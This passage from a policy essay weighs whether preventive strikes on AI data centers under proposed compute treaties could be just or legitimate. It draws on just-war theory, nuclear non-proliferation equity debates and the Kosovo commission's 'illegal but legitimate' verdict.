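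But McMahan then asks what the target has done to become liable to attack, so that force would not wrong it. He draws an analogy with punishment, arguing that it would be unjust to imprison people who had committed no crime, even if prison's only purpose were to protect the public. The law does punish some preparations for crime, such as conspiracy, but it requires a specific wrongful act. In the paralysis case the enemy has been planning a murder, whereas a holdout's engineers have been planning to train a model.

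Recklessness can also make someone liable to force. If a driver knows his truck's brakes have failed and is about to take it down a crowded hill, bystanders may surely slash the tires. A government that knew its training run was likely to end in disaster would be in a similar position, but one that had good reason to think the run was safe would not, even if it turned out to be wrong. The government's recklessness would not make the night-shift technicians or the people who live next to the power station liable, so sabotage that disabled the chips without injuring anyone would be much easier to defend than missiles.

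McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but is very rarely justifiable in practice. David Rodin was more pessimistic in *Preemption* (2007), a collection he edited with Henry Shue. Rodin argued that nobody can predict a war's long-term results well enough to justify it by its good consequences, and that a state that has not yet done wrong has given others no grounds for self-defence. Neta Crawford, another contributor, thought a doctrine of preventive war would make the world less secure.

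In outline, Shue would allow a single early strike if it were urgent, limited to removing the danger, based on well-verified intelligence, and approved by a suitable multilateral body. A strike on an empty data center could be limited in this way better than most wars could. To meet the other conditions, a compute coalition would have to obtain evidence and approval.

Rodin's worry about consequences is hard to answer for AI. The invented sum depended on a strike preventing catastrophe for the long term, but the target could rebuild, perhaps underground and with more determination. Banta (2018) calls schemes like Buchanan and Keohane's "cosmopolitan preventive war" and rejects them in an article that also deals with justice after war. For a compute coalition, the period after a strike could last decades. The coalition would have to inspect the country, bomb it again from time to time, or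 persuade it to join, which may be hard after destroying its data center with missiles.

Defenders of preventive force can argue that banning it doesn't work either. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) argued that governments should limit such force and make it more legitimate instead of giving it up, and predicted that the failure in Iraq would make consensus on another preventive war "close to impossible." The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 without that consensus. These attacks support the case for a better procedure, since states use preventive force anyway, but they also suggest that strong states would ignore the procedure when it went against them.

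### How the two drafts score

Neither published draft comes close to meeting Buchanan and Keohane's conditions. In the table, "book draft" means MIRI's draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Condition | Book draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker shows its evidence to a broader body first | No. One member may strike alone | No. Same rule |
| Critics can question the evidence before the strike | No | No |
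| An impartial body reviews the strike | Partly. Fifteen members review it, and the attacker may be one of them | Hardly. The United States and China review it |
| False claims bring penalties | Partly. Penalties cover unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted strikes | Same, if both countries agree |
| The attacker deposits money for the victim | No | No |
| The target has a right to be heard | No | No |

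The book draft provides for better review than the draft by Scher and colleagues because its council is larger and mostly elected. In the Scher draft, the reviewers would be the two countries with the most to gain from keeping others out of advanced AI. But the book draft doesn't require the attacker to abstain, and every member of its council would still be a party to the treaty whose rules the target rejected.

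Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that members will wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. They are right that a treaty cannot prevent a desperate government from acting alone, just as laws against murder cannot prevent every murder, but the treaty doesn't have to promise in advance that nobody will object.

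Both drafts make that promise for any measured strike, whether or not anyone has reviewed the evidence. A better draft could protect only strikes that an independent panel had approved beforehand. A member that struck without approval would risk losing its deposit if the panel found against it. Governments could still act alone in a real emergency, but they would have a strong reason not to do so on a weak suspicion.

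The easiest improvement would be to give the accused state a hearing. The drafts already give a member five days to answer another member's concern, and negotiators could extend this right to any accused state. If the coalition feared that the target would use the time to hide its chips or move its model, it could ask the target to pause its training run and admit neutral observers during the hearing. A refusal would be useful evidence. Members could show secret intelligence to a few vetted judges, though some governments would still rather strike than reveal how they learned about a cluster.

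### A treaty for those who already have AI

Many governments would object to the judges even if the judges worked carefully. A compute treaty that began today would leave the United States and China with the best models, most of the leading AI companies and a great many chips. It would then forbid latecomers to build the same things, under threat of attack.

Developing countries have long made this complaint about nuclear weapons. In 1971 João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, described the NPT as part of an attempt to freeze the existing distribution of power. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in 2004 that the world could not keep treating nuclear weapons as morally wrong for some countries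 and acceptable for others.

Governments now say similar things about digital technology. In September 2023 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, met in Havana with China and rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also means ensuring access for all, especially in the global South. These governments would probably oppose a plan for airstrikes, though neither statement was a response to one.

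The reply is that a compute treaty's main rule would be fairer than the NPT's. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the training limit would apply to everyone. American and Chinese companies would give up the most, because they train the largest models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Any country could join and share in the AI services that remain. If the danger is real, poor countries have as much to lose from it as rich ones, and far less power to prevent it without a treaty.

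This reply is strong on new training, but equal limits from now on would preserve an unequal starting point. The two leading countries could keep running models that their companies had already trained far above the limit, while a country with no such models could never build one. The two countries would also have more control over how the treaty works. Under the November 2025 agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other countries, and the two governments would provide auditors to work inside some of those countries' organizations. The technical body would have to pass all its information to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

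The two texts differ most in how members can change the rules. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council, initially just the United States and China, can amend the whole text by consensus. Other parties to the agreement can only make recommendations, so a state could join and later be bound by rules it never accepted. In MIRI's book draft, any party can block an amendment. That makes the treaty slower to adapt, but it protects states such as Kenya or Peru from having new rules imposed on them.

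Unequal institutions can still be legitimate. In their later paper, Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can have the right to rule without being fully just, if it respects basic rights, roughly does what it claims to do, and brings benefits that nobody could get without it. Applying this test to the Security Council, they rate it poorly on openness and accountability and see no compelling moral reason for the veto, but conclude that it is legitimate because it does enough good. Treaty members could argue that a two-country council is legitimate on the same grounds if it prevents extinction.

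The comparison has limits. Nearly every state has accepted the Security Council's authority by joining the UN, but a non-party has not accepted the coalition's. Buchanan and Keohane also expect an institution to take account of everyone with a proper stake in its decisions, and neither draft does this for outsiders. They add that an institution works badly if most people believe it has no right to rule. Governments that saw the treaty as a cartel might refuse overflight rights, withhold intelligence or help a holdout hide its chips.

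The leading AI states could do much to ease doubts about their motives. They could give countries without large AI industries a majority on the panel that approves strikes. They could also retire their own largest models or share them on equal terms. If a coalition refused to do either, it would be harder to believe that safety was its only motive.

### Could a strike be illegal but legitimate?

An independent commission judged NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia illegal but legitimate. If a coalition's strike on a data center broke the UN Charter, its supporters could cite that judgment to argue that some illegal wars are right. Buchanan and Keohane cite the commission's report when they distinguish legality from legitimacy, and the distinction is sound. Whether the Kosovo case supports such a strike depends on why the commission considered NATO's war legitimate.

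By March 1999, Serbian and Yugoslav forces had killed many civilians in Kosovo and driven hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. International monitors had seen some of the results, and peace talks in France had failed. NATO, which then had 19 members, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn it and lost by 12 votes to three. Human Rights Watch later estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians.

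Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a Swedish politician, led the commission. It considered the war legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression. For future cases, it suggested that civilians must be suffering severely, the attackers' main aim must be to protect them, and force must have a reasonable chance of succeeding. The case is stronger if the action has collective support, the UN Security Council has not condemned it, and the attackers seek no territory or profit.

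A strike on a training run would fail the first of these because nobody is suffering yet. In Kosovo, governments argued about what to do, but they could see burned villages and refugees. Over a training run, they would argue about whether there was a victim at all. Under either draft, a single state could also strike without collective support. The phrase might extend to a case in which a holdout's AI was already causing mass deaths abroad and a veto had stopped the Council from acting. In that case, a broad coalition that destroyed the computers and then left would have a good claim to the commission's verdict.

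Many governments never accepted that verdict even for Kosovo. At a summit in Havana in April 2000, the Group of 77 rejected a right of humanitarian intervention because it has no basis in the UN Charter. Several of the governments that bombed Yugoslavia did not want to set a precedent. German Foreign Minister Klaus Kinkel told his parliament in October 1998 that NATO's decision must not become a precedent. The German lawyer Bruno Simma thought the bombing was very close to legal, but warned that repeated exceptions would erode the rule against using force.

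Simma's warning is a problem for anyone who wants to write the Kosovo verdict into a treaty. The commission judged a single war after it had ended, with the evidence available. A government that acts on its own conscience in such a case risks being condemned by others. Article XII of both drafts would remove much of that risk in advance for a class of future attacks on countries that nobody has yet accused of anything.
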